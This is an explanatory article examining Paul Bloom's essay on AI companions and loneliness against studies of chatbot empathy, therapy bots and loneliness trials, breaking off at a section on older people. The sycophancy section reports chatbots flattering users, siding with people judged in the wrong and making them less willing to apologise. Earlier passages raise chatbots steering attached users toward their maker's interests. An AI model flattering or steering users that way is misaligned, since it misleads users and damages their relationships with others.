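# Paul Bloom's New Yorker essay on AI companions and loneliness

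## What does the essay argue, and why does Bloom want lonely people to have AI companions?

*A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* is an essay by Paul Bloom about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, comfort or romance. They include both chatbots built for that purpose and general assistants like ChatGPT. The New Yorker published the essay online on July 14, 2025, and in print in the July 21 issue as *Losing Loneliness*. Bloom is a professor of psychology at the University of Toronto, known outside the field mainly for his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, which argues that feeling other people's pain is a biased guide to helping them and that a less emotional "rational compassion" is a better one.

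In the first half of the essay, Bloom argues that severe loneliness does terrible damage and that too few people have the time to relieve it. Chatbots already offer a comfort many users value, he says, and withholding it from someone with no other company comes close to cruelty. But in the second half, he writes that loneliness works like hunger, pushing people back towards each other and making them mend the habits that drive others away, and that a companion that always flatters removes this pressure. He therefore wants companions for people who cannot act on their loneliness, especially the old and the cognitively impaired, and worries about everyone else, especially the young. He does not expect a catastrophe, since plenty of people will abstain and users can ask their chatbots for less flattery.

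Loneliness is the painful feeling that your relationships fall short of what you want or need. Social isolation is having few contacts with other people, which a researcher can count and the isolated person may not mind. Solitude is being alone without feeling lonely. Bloom's case for AI companions concerns chronic loneliness, which lasts for months or years. He distinguishes it from passing loneliness with a passage from Zoë Heller's novel *Notes on a Scandal*, whose narrator describes building a whole weekend around a trip to the launderette.

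### The paper behind the essay

The essay grew out of *In Praise of Empathic AI*, a three-page article that Bloom published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2024 with the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and C. Daryl Cameron and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. The four had disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing. In the article, they set aside whether a language model can have empathy and focus on the impression its words make on the recipient. They claim that this impression can leave people feeling heard and cared for, even if they know that a machine produced the words.

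Part of their evidence came from their own conversations with ChatGPT, which used prompts modelled on classic empathy experiments. ChatGPT did not tire, avoid strangers, favour one ethnic or religious group, or bend rules of fairness for the person it was consoling. Human empathizers do all of these things, so praise of machine empathy from the author of *Against Empathy* is less of a reversal than it looks. *Computer says "No"* (2022), a critique of empathetic chatbots, had already made the related point that anyone who accepts the argument of Bloom's book should consider building agents of rational compassion instead of imitations of human feeling. Still, a few trial conversations with one product are weak evidence of how such systems treat millions of users.

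Much of the article concerns harm. Users who get used to tireless sympathy from AI may find the more limited sympathy of humans disappointing, and end up lonelier. People might leave consoling to machines and get worse at it themselves. A chatbot could steer attached users towards its maker's interests, or sympathise with someone's wish to exploit a partner. Inzlicht and colleagues also call it dishonest to deploy such systems without telling users what they are talking to. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) later admitted that the article's title was click-bait. The article was mainly a defence of AI against the neuroscientist Anat Perry, who had argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy.

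In a May 2024 letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, Garriy Shteynberg, Perry and eight others took up the question that the four had set aside. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) argue in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* that asking a person for sympathy is often an imposition and often brings unwelcome advice. They predict that people who always have a machine available will stop asking each other for sympathy, and then stop giving it. Landes and Everett propose an alternative in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), published in the journal that carried the original article, suggests that the source of sympathy matters because recipients can infer something about closeness and future commitment from a person's empathy, but can infer less once it takes little effort or is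 automated.

The argument about kindness seems the most awkward for Bloom, because the harm falls on people other than the user. But it has the least force in the case he cares most about, people who have nobody to ask, since an AI companion can't lead them to ask other people less.

### How harmful is loneliness, and who suffers from it?

Bloom begins with health, citing a 2023 report by Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, to link loneliness to cardiovascular disease, dementia, stroke and premature death. He adds that persistent loneliness is worse for health than obesity or a sedentary life, and comparable to smoking more than half a pack of cigarettes a day. Murthy's report, *Our Epidemic of Loneliness and Isolation*, makes a similar comparison, to smoking up to fifteen cigarettes a day, but it is about lack of social connection, a broad category that includes isolation and poor support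 as well as the feeling of loneliness.

The comparison goes back to work by the psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad. In 2010, she and her colleagues pooled 148 studies and found that people with stronger social relationships had 50% better odds of surviving the follow-up period. Few of those studies measured how lonely people felt. Murthy gives a 26% higher risk of premature death for loneliness by itself and 29% for social isolation.

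The slip matters because an AI companion can, at best, change how its user feels. It doesn't add human contact or send anyone to check on a person who has stopped answering the phone. If isolation itself causes some of the harm, that harm would remain even if a companion completely relieved the user's loneliness. The figures are also correlations, and illness causes loneliness as well as the other way round. Chronic loneliness is miserable whatever it does to physical health, and that may be enough to support Bloom's case, but he can't assume that AI companions would also save lives.

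His claim about age is less well supported. He writes that chronic loneliness, like cancer, is a tragedy for the young and a grim fact of life for the old, and that roughly half of Americans over sixty say they feel lonely, depending on how the question is phrased. Recent surveys mostly find more loneliness among the young. In a Pew Research Center survey published in January 2025, 22% of American adults under fifty said they felt lonely or isolated "all or most of the time", compared with 9% of those aged fifty and over. The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection estimated in 2025 that between 17% and 21% of people aged 13 to 29 feel lonely, compared with about 12% of older people. In Murthy's own report, the rate of loneliness among young adults was almost twice that among people over 65.

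Some evidence supports Bloom here. In 2024, Eileen Graham and colleagues combined nine longitudinal studies and found that loneliness falls from young adulthood to midlife and rises again in old age. Surveys that ask how often people feel lonely also don't measure how long the loneliness has lasted or whether anything could end it. An eighty-five-year-old widow who has outlived all her friends has fewer remedies than a first-year student. So although old age is a poor guide to who is lonely, it may well be a fair guide to whose loneliness is hard to end.

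### Is there really nobody else?

Bloom observes that the rich can pay for company, but there isn't enough money or manpower to give every lonely person someone sympathetic to talk to day after day. Pets help some people, but not everyone can look after one. Bloom gives no figures for the shortage of human company. On the related shortage of mental health care, one of the researchers behind Therabot, a therapy chatbot, told Theravive that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for each provider. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a broader shortage, in which demand for empathy exceeds supply because empathizing is taxing and people avoid it.

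Both points support Bloom, up to a limit. Loneliness is not a psychiatric disorder, and a lonely person may need a neighbour more than a clinician. But the supply of neighbours, visitors and lunch clubs depends partly on what a society chooses to fund, and a cheap chatbot could make that society less willing to fund them. Even so, someone who is alone tonight lacks company, whatever the cause of the shortage.

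### What people get from a machine

Bloom relies on two studies to show that chatbots offer something of value. In the older one, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly drew 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public's medical questions. They gave the same questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, December 2022). Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated 45.1% of its answers "empathetic" or "very empathetic", against 4.6% of the doctors', the roughly tenfold difference that Bloom reports.

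The result comes from a model that is now several generations old, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the design. The judges were co-authors of the study, and no patients rated the answers. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, so the judges may have mistaken length for warmth. Length does not fully explain the result, though, since the judges still preferred the chatbot in 62% of evaluations when they compared it with the longest quarter of the doctors' answers.

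Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, corrected two of these faults. They took 65 of the original questions and asked 1,454 members of the public to imagine being the patient. They varied both who wrote each answer and who the participants thought wrote it. The results, on a five-point empathy scale, were as follows.

| | Participants believed a doctor wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
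|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A doctor wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

People preferred the chatbot's answers under either label, and they liked every answer more when it was attributed to a doctor. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You* describes an experiment in which Perry found a similar effect of belief. A thousand people shared a recent emotional experience and received a reply written by AI. Those who thought a human had written it felt better.

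None of these people could choose whom to turn to. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, two of them Bloom's co-authors, gave participants that choice. They imagined distressing situations, such as arriving to visit a father and finding that he had died in his sleep, and picked a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". The labels were accurate. Participants mildly preferred the human deck, picking it 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in the first three of the four studies. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher when they picked them. This fits Bloom's position fairly well, since most people would rather hear from a person but the machine's words still comfort them.

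### Crockett's objection and the Therabot trial

Molly Crockett, a cognitive scientist, wrote in the Guardian that such contests are "rigged against us humans" because they require people to perform emotionless transactions as if they were bots. Crockett argues that people with a frightening diagnosis want care from someone in their lives, not advice from a chatbot.

The studies themselves give good support to the first part of this. The doctors on r/AskDocs were volunteers typing short notes to strangers, and the coders whom Ruben and colleagues trained found their answers far more hurried than ChatGPT's. In the second study by Wenger and colleagues, where undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, the AI led by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale of empathy. In the third, where the replies came from crisis responders and other people whom raters had picked out as highly empathetic,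 the lead shrank to about 0.2. All of these comparisons used written replies, so none of them tested the empathy of a friend who sits up all night with someone.

Bloom concedes that people often need another person, and sometimes just a hug, but he replies that not everyone has those options. He quotes a Reddit user who, crying and with no one to talk to, opened ChatGPT by instinct and felt understood. For someone with no human option, a chatbot only has to be better than nothing, so how chatbots compare with doctors is irrelevant to Bloom's argument as well as Crockett's.

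The second study Bloom cites makes that comparison. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Therabot users were prompted daily to talk to it for four weeks, then could use it as they wished for four more. At both four and eight weeks, their symptoms had fallen significantly more than the waiting-list group's. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with the program, and they rated their working bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the study as the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot.

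The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is a weak test of therapy because it cannot separate the effect of Therabot's conversation from the effect of daily attention or of expecting to improve. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial against an active alternative, and Bloom says that nobody yet knows how Therabot compares with real therapists. The larger problem for his argument is that the trial measured psychiatric symptoms rather than loneliness, and did not select people who had nobody to talk to. Therabot's makers also trained it on therapist–patient dialogues written by experts, and staff monitored it, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate replies. A lonely person using an ordinary companion app has no such staff monitoring the conversation. The trial makes it plausible that a chatbot can help a suffering person,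 but finding out whether companions relieve loneliness will require trials of companions.

### The opiate analogy

Bloom argues that refusing even to explore AI companions begins to look "almost cruel" if severe loneliness is ruinous, no human help is coming and a machine gives some comfort. This modest conclusion holds despite most of the corrections above. It requires only that the machine give some relief to people who would otherwise have none, so it doesn't depend on mortality statistics or on AI doing better than doctors.

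Bloom compares companions to opiates to show why the same reasoning does not extend to everybody. Most people would allow a dying patient in pain to have opiates, but few would hand them out to a teenager. The patient's pain no longer serves a purpose, and dependence has little time to do harm. A teenager may need to find out what is causing the pain, and dependence could do harm for decades.

The opiate analogy works well for the two extremes but less well for the people in between. This is a problem because surveys by age show that many young people are in serious pain too. A nineteen-year-old who has been lonely for three years is not like a dying patient, but telling that person to heed the pain assumes they can do something about it. Opiates also come through a doctor, who at least tries to tell one kind of patient from the other, while anyone with a phone can open ChatGPT.

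## Is loneliness a useful signal that AI companions would silence?

The second half of Bloom's essay rests on the signal account of loneliness, his comparison of it with hunger. His argument has four premises:

1. Loneliness evolved to push people towards each other.
2. People who act on it get corrective feedback, meaning reactions such as boredom or hurt that show them what to change in their behaviour.
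3. An AI companion takes away the pain without supplying the human contact.
4. It also flatters its user, so the corrective feedback stops.

If all four are true, people who could have acted on their loneliness lose something when an AI companion relieves it. Bloom makes an exception for people who could not have acted on it, because they lose nothing.

He supports the argument by comparing loneliness to boredom, which is also unpleasant and, he thinks, useful, because it drives people to find something interesting to do. In *Will AI cure loneliness?*, a 2025 podcast conversation with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, Bloom describes having a free hour and choosing to struggle with the boredom and loneliness instead of picking up a phone or chatting with a bot. The comparison also gives him a precedent, since phones have already made boredom nearly optional. We know from this that people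 will take an easy remedy for a useful discomfort if they carry it with them.

It is harder to know whether they are worse off. Eagleman is unsure that they are, since the same phones give everyone access to the latest research and the pace of discovery has never been faster. But that is poor evidence about what a bored child would have invented. The comparison also fails at the third premise. A good podcast cures boredom because a bored listener lacks only something interesting, but a lonely person lacks other people.

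### Does isolation work like hunger?

The idea that loneliness is a useful signal comes largely from John Cacioppo, a neuroscientist at the University of Chicago who died in 2018. He argued that early humans depended on each other for food and protection, so people who felt pain when cut off, and repaired their relationships because of it, were more likely to survive and have children. If he was right, people should crave company after isolation much as they crave food after fasting.

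In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (2020), Livia Tomova and colleagues compared isolation with hunger in 40 healthy adults with plenty of friends. Each spent ten hours alone, without social media, email or fiction, and on another day went ten hours without food. After the isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than before. On a 100-point scale, the group's craving for company averaged 66 after isolation, compared with 80 for food after the fast.

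The researchers then scanned participants' brains while showing them pictures of their favourite social activities, their favourite foods, and flowers. In the parts of the midbrain most sensitive to reward, the response to social pictures was stronger after isolation than after fasting, and the response to food pictures was stronger after fasting. However, the response to social pictures was not significantly stronger after isolation than on an ordinary day. The self-reports of craving therefore support the comparison with hunger better than the scans do.

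In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023) kept 30 women alone for eight hours. They also found that loneliness and the desire for contact rose, but only about half as much as hunger and the desire for food rose on a day without meals. Isolation lowered the women's energy about as much as going without food did. They then followed 87 adults during a COVID-19 lockdown. Energy also fell on days without contact among those who lived alone or described themselves as very sociable.

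Bloom's argument also requires people to act on the craving, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In *The role of state feelings of loneliness in the situational regulation*, Reissmann, Stollberg and colleagues (2021) asked 65 students several times a day for two weeks how lonely they felt and how much contact they had had. Feeling lonely sometimes led to more contact later in the day and sometimes to less, depending partly on how much company the student had already had.

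### When loneliness makes people withdraw

Cacioppo's own research offers an explanation for the withdrawal. He and the psychologist Louise Hawkley developed a model, quoted at length in *Loneliness correlates and associations with health variables in the general population*, in which feeling isolated amounts to feeling unsafe. The lonely person starts watching for signs of rejection without realising it, expects encounters to go badly and remembers the ones that did. This guardedness puts other people off, and their coolness seems to confirm the person's fears. Hawkley and Cacioppo call this a "self-reinforcing loneliness loop".

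Loneliness thus produces two opposing urges, to approach people and to avoid them. *Away from the herd* (2024) suggests that this conflict is central to lonely people's distress, and *This too shall pass?* finds that which urge is stronger depends on how long people expect the feeling to last. In *Alone in a Crowd* (2023), people who reported their feelings as they went about their days wanted to withdraw more when they felt lonelier. Loneliness was also associated with a larger drop in well-being when they were with others than when they were alone. Among Tomova's well-connected volunteers, those who had been somewhat lonelier before the experiment craved company less after ten hours without it, which hints at the same pattern.

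The evidence that lonely people are especially alert to threat is less consistent. *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information* (Restrepo, Silver and colleagues, 2025) combined four studies in which 414 people named the ink colour of words on a screen. If lonely people cannot help noticing social threats, negative social words should have slowed them down more than other words did, but the researchers found no such effect. But the task captures only one kind of distraction, and eye-tracking studies have found that lonely adults look at socially threatening images sooner than others do. The loop also fits the evidence on treatment. *Loneliness as Cause* (2023) discusses a meta-analysis in which Masi and colleagues found that therapies aimed at lonely people's distorted beliefs about others were effective, and explained this by the same loop.

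This is a serious problem for Bloom because it suggests that the signal may work worst for the loneliest people. A student who feels lonely in the first week of term may well knock on a neighbour's door. After three years of loneliness, the same student may be convinced that the neighbours would rather not be disturbed. More pain is unlikely to help by then, so relieving it does less harm than Bloom's argument implies. His exception would then have to include many of the young people he most wants to keep away from companions. They need someone to question their belief that nobody likes them, and a companion could do that, but it could also agree with them.

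### Loved but lonely

Bloom's second premise is easy to accept in the cases he describes to Eagleman. You tell a boring story, see the listener's attention drift, and tell a better one next time. Awkward teenagers learn to flirt and inconsiderate ones learn to listen. Bloom thinks such lessons make us better people as well as better company.

The philosopher Kaitlyn Creasy describes a case whose lesson is less obvious. She came home from Europe with new interests that her friends and family could not share, and felt painfully lonely among people who loved her. She sees this as a hazard of being human. People change, and those who used to understand them may no longer do so, through no one's fault. Bloom also sees some practical advice in the experience, since a returning traveller whose friends look bored could learn to talk about the trip in a way that interests them.

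They could both be right, but the example exposes a weakness in the idea of corrective feedback. A friend's blank look might mean that you are telling the story badly, that you are telling it to the wrong person, or that the two of you have grown apart. The pain is much the same in each case, so you can't use it to work out which one you are in. Some people learn the wrong lesson from it and stop mentioning what they care about most. A gay teenager in a hostile town gets a lot of feedback, and nearly all of it is harmful.

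An AI companion would have discussed Creasy's new interests with her at any hour, and that might have comforted her. It might also have removed her reason to look for someone else who shared them, or to keep trying with the friends she had. Loneliness could therefore have been useful even if she hadn't made a mistake, because it would have led her to seek out other people, some of whom might have understood.

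### What a companion can't supply

Bloom concedes that a companion could make someone much happier than a human partner could, at least in the short term. But he told Eagleman that it lacks a mind. He said a chatbot doesn't choose to be with him, any more than a lamp chooses to come on when he flips the switch, and he wants company that he can impress, disappoint and make laugh. He would be disappointed if one of his sons left a girlfriend for a chatbot, for the same reason he would not want a son to spend his life asleep in a machine that supplied wonderful dreams. That thought experiment comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, and Bloom admits that it is hard to argue with anyone who is unmoved by it.

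This claim about what makes a life good goes beyond Cacioppo's theory. Loneliness is a feeling, so someone who feels fully understood by a chatbot is, by the usual definition, not lonely. Bloom has to say that this person is still missing something. That is plausible, and in some ways true, since a chatbot can't drive anyone home from hospital. But if a user knows all this and still prefers the chatbot, a theory of why loneliness evolved won't show that they are wrong.

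### Flattery and the missing apology

The best evidence for Bloom's fourth premise appeared after his essay and concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post selected. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

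The researchers also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it. After eight rounds, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

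The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. Willingness to make amends was 28% lower in one and 21% lower in the other. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Participants' judgements did not differ significantly by whether they thought a human or an AI had written the reply, or by whether its tone was warm or machine-like.

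The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This could be particularly harmful to someone in the loop that Hawkley and Cacioppo describe, who already suspects that friends are hostile and needs to hear that those friends may have been tired or busy.

In the experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, but did not follow up to see whether they reconciled. They also did not select participants who were lonely or used AI companions. The human answers they compared with the AI's were fairly stern. For general advice, these answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Close friends would probably take your side more often than a columnist would.

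Bloom also worries that a companion never reacts badly to the user's company. The philosopher Carissa Véliz shares this worry. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring.’*, a report on a panel discussion in April 2026, she calls other people's frustration painful but valuable feedback. Cheng's experiments didn't address whether people learn that they are boring, but the results suggest that flattery can damage a user's relationships with other people, which is arguably worse than leaving the user dull to talk to.

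### Could a franker companion be a place to practise?

Eagleman objects that Bloom is combining two features of companions, their constant availability and their flattery. He says the availability will not change and may be a good thing, while companies can fix the flattery. He points out that OpenAI withdrew an overly sycophantic version of ChatGPT after users disliked it. He imagines a companion that tells a young user when a remark was hurtful or self-centered. It would be a "sandbox" where young people could make mistakes before trying again with real people.

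Bloom agrees that this could help, and says he would have benefited from the practice as an awkward, shy boy. But he asks what happens if people enjoy the sandbox more than the real world. He sees no technical barrier to a franker chatbot, and notes that users can already tell theirs to stop "sucking up", though he doubts many will want to.

Cheng and colleagues' findings give each of them some support. Three quarters of the people who got a disapproving reply went on to apologise or admit fault, so a frank chatbot may well prompt people to make up with each other. The experiments had no neutral condition to show what people would have written without the reply, so it isn't clear how much of this the chatbot caused. But participants rated the flattering replies as better, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot. Eagleman expects flattery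 to become boring quickly, and one conversation is too short to test that.

Practice with a machine can work even though nothing is at stake, as it does for pilots in flight simulators. But pilots train in order to fly, and their employers make sure that they do. Nobody makes sure that the user of a companion goes on to talk to people, and a company that earns money from the time people spend with its product has little reason to. Relying on users to ask for criticism would not help much either, since the people who need it most are probably the least likely to ask. Even a perfectly frank companion would not refute the third premise, because the user would still be talking to nobody.

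### Who cannot act on their loneliness?

Bloom gives Eagleman the example of an eighty-year-old in an institution who has no visitors, can't afford to pay for company, and may have dementia that makes conversation difficult. He says it would be "monstrous" to deny this person a satisfying chatbot, and compares doing so to banning pets because they are not good enough partners.

The example combines very different problems. Dementia can prevent someone from learning from other people's reactions, and loneliness will not change that. Bloom's exception is strongest here, although he and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that it is dishonest to let people talk to such a system without telling them what it is. A person with dementia may forget as soon as they are told.

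A lack of visitors is different, because someone could arrange visits. Many older people are lonely because they have stopped driving or can no longer follow conversation at a crowded table. They still want company and know how to behave in it. Some of them could act on their loneliness as well as anyone if they had a lift to the lunch club or a working hearing aid. Grouping them with the person with advanced dementia treats a fixable problem, such as a missing bus service, as part of old age itself.

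This doesn't mean they should go without a companion while they wait for the hearing aid. But loneliness can also prompt other people to act. A mother who complains that she never sees anyone may get a visit from her son, and a care home that hears the same complaint from ten residents may organise an outing. If companions keep the residents content, the complaints may stop and nobody will organise anything. Anyone who gives a companion to an older person should therefore track how often that person sees other people, as well as asking how they feel.

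Younger people who have been lonely for years are also partly unable to act, because they expect rejection. Therapy can change that expectation, so they too are a poor fit for an exception meant for people whom nothing else will help. Bloom accepts that there is no clear line between those who can act and those who can't. He doesn't expect the law to draw one, because people wouldn't tolerate a government that rationed their chatbots. So in practice, most users will decide for themselves whether the exception covers them, and those who see other people as hostile because of long loneliness will very likely decide that it does.

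## Do AI companions relieve loneliness, and for whom?

The title of Bloom's essay implies that AI companions will relieve loneliness, and he worries that they will do it too well. Most of the studies that followed users for weeks or months came out after the essay, and they suggest that he was too optimistic about the relief. Companions make people feel less lonely for a while, but over longer periods they seem to have little effect on the average user's loneliness or to make it slightly worse.

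### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The main evidence for short-term relief comes from experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). People rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion for fifteen minutes. Their loneliness fell about as much as that of people who talked to a human stranger, and more than that of people who watched YouTube.

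Knowledge at Wharton describes a further experiment that compared three versions of a chatbot. A useless one had no effect on loneliness, a helpful one that showed no empathy had a small effect, and one that was helpful, friendly and empathetic had the largest effect. In a week-long study, participants who talked to a companion called Jessie for fifteen minutes a day also felt less lonely. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of the research, lonelier people benefited more, but the relief was temporary. Jessie ran on GPT-3, which is now outdated, so current chatbots might do better.

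People who rate their loneliness before and after talking to a kind chatbot can probably guess what the researchers hope to see. De Freitas and colleagues checked for this with a study that measured loneliness only afterwards, and they still found the effect. The comparison with a stranger is a harder problem, because the main value of fifteen minutes with a stranger, for a lonely person, is that the stranger might become a friend.

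### A stranger or a chatbot for two weeks

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. The study was for Li's thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025). Students in one group each texted a first-year student they didn't know. Those in another texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to behave like a caring friend. The third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All the students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

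Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Students who used the chatbot Sam did report less negative mood. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suspects Sam lacked this reciprocity, since people need to give support as well as receive it. After the study, students with human partners were the most likely to keep texting.

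The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the human pairs had briefly met in person before they started, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both could have favoured the human pairs, but they don't explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal.

The trial also weakens Bloom's argument from scarcity, at least for students. He says there aren't enough sympathetic people to go round, but these students needed another new student rather than a trained listener. That other student was probably a bit lonely too, and a university has thousands of new students. It could pair them up for less than the price of a chatbot subscription.

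### Longer and larger trials

Li's students were all at one university, and Sam was a research chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a much larger trial in France. They asked half of 12,365 adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half, the control group, carried on as usual. The AI group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often.

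In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Fréget suggests a reason: an AI conversation may reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend. This is plausible, but the control group had no daily task. Anyone told to talk about their private life every day for a month might brood more, even if they wrote in a diary instead of talking to a machine. Unlike users of companion apps, the participants also hadn't sought out these conversations. So the trial is strong evidence against telling the general public to confide in AI, but weaker evidence about someone who has downloaded a companion because nobody else is around.

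Two smaller trials found less. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent three weeks either talking to Replika, a well-known companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how engaging its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with other people or emotional dependence on the chatbot.

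People who chose to use the chatbot more in the MIT and OpenAI trial had worse outcomes. Although the trial was randomized, it didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* notes that ChatGPT isn't built for emotional support, so a purpose-built companion might affect people differently.

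### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Dunnigan Folk and Dunn tried to separate the two directions by following people for longer. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots socially more often. People who increased their social use of chatbots also felt more isolated four months later.

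Folk and Dunn got the second finding only when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling more disconnected. Dunn thinks the broader measure captures something more stable, which a few months of chatting would be unlikely to change. That may be right, but a survey can't rule out other causes, such as a divorce that slowly makes a person both lonelier and keener on chatbots. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and advise caution.

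In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that starving people should eat chips if they have nothing else, but shouldn't let them replace proper food. This is close to Bloom's position, except that Bloom expects AI companions to satisfy the need for company.

### What happens when people give up AI

If chatbots make people lonelier, giving them up should reduce loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices.

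Loneliness fell about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group, a small effect. The group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. Working time didn't change noticeably. Two weeks after the break ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the others.

About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said afterwards that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues think AI assistants remove small occasions for contact, even when people aren't using them for company. But only about 8% of the fourteen-day group described turning to people in this way, and 42% noticed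 little or no change in their social lives.

The trial has some weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. People also knew which group they were in, and someone who has given up ChatGPT for a fortnight may expect to feel closer to other people. But their general mood and well-being didn't improve, and you might expect those to improve too if they were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

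### Is the signal being silenced?

The results from France and from Zhao's trial fit only half of Bloom's prediction that AI companions will numb loneliness and so keep people apart. The French participants ate alone more often, and Zhao's participants saw more people once they stopped using AI. But in both trials, people felt lonelier with AI than without it. If AI had been numbing their loneliness, they should have felt lonelier after giving it up, at least at first.

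For most users, then, the greater danger may be that AI deepens their loneliness rather than dulling it as a signal. In one way that is reassuring for Bloom, since people who still feel lonely still have a reason to do something about it. But the French participants felt lonelier and still spent more evenings alone, which looks more like the withdrawal that Hawkley and Cacioppo describe than like a hunger for company.

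Bloom could answer that the numbing happens over hours. Someone who feels lonely at eight in the evening talks to a companion, feels better by half past eight and doesn't call a friend. After a month of this, that person has seen fewer friends and is lonelier overall. This explanation would reconcile De Freitas's experiments with the French trial. Bloom would then be right about how companions do harm, but wrong about how long the comfort lasts. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask people about their loneliness and their plans several times a day.

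Whether AI keeps people apart depends a lot on what they use it for. Dunn and two colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation in real life. This is good evidence for Eagleman's idea of a chatbot as a place to practise, but these people had a particular person to talk to and a reason to do it soon, which a companion that just keeps someone company doesn't provide.

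### Older people

The evidence on older people, who are central to Bloom's exception, is more encouraging than the rest, but also much weaker.

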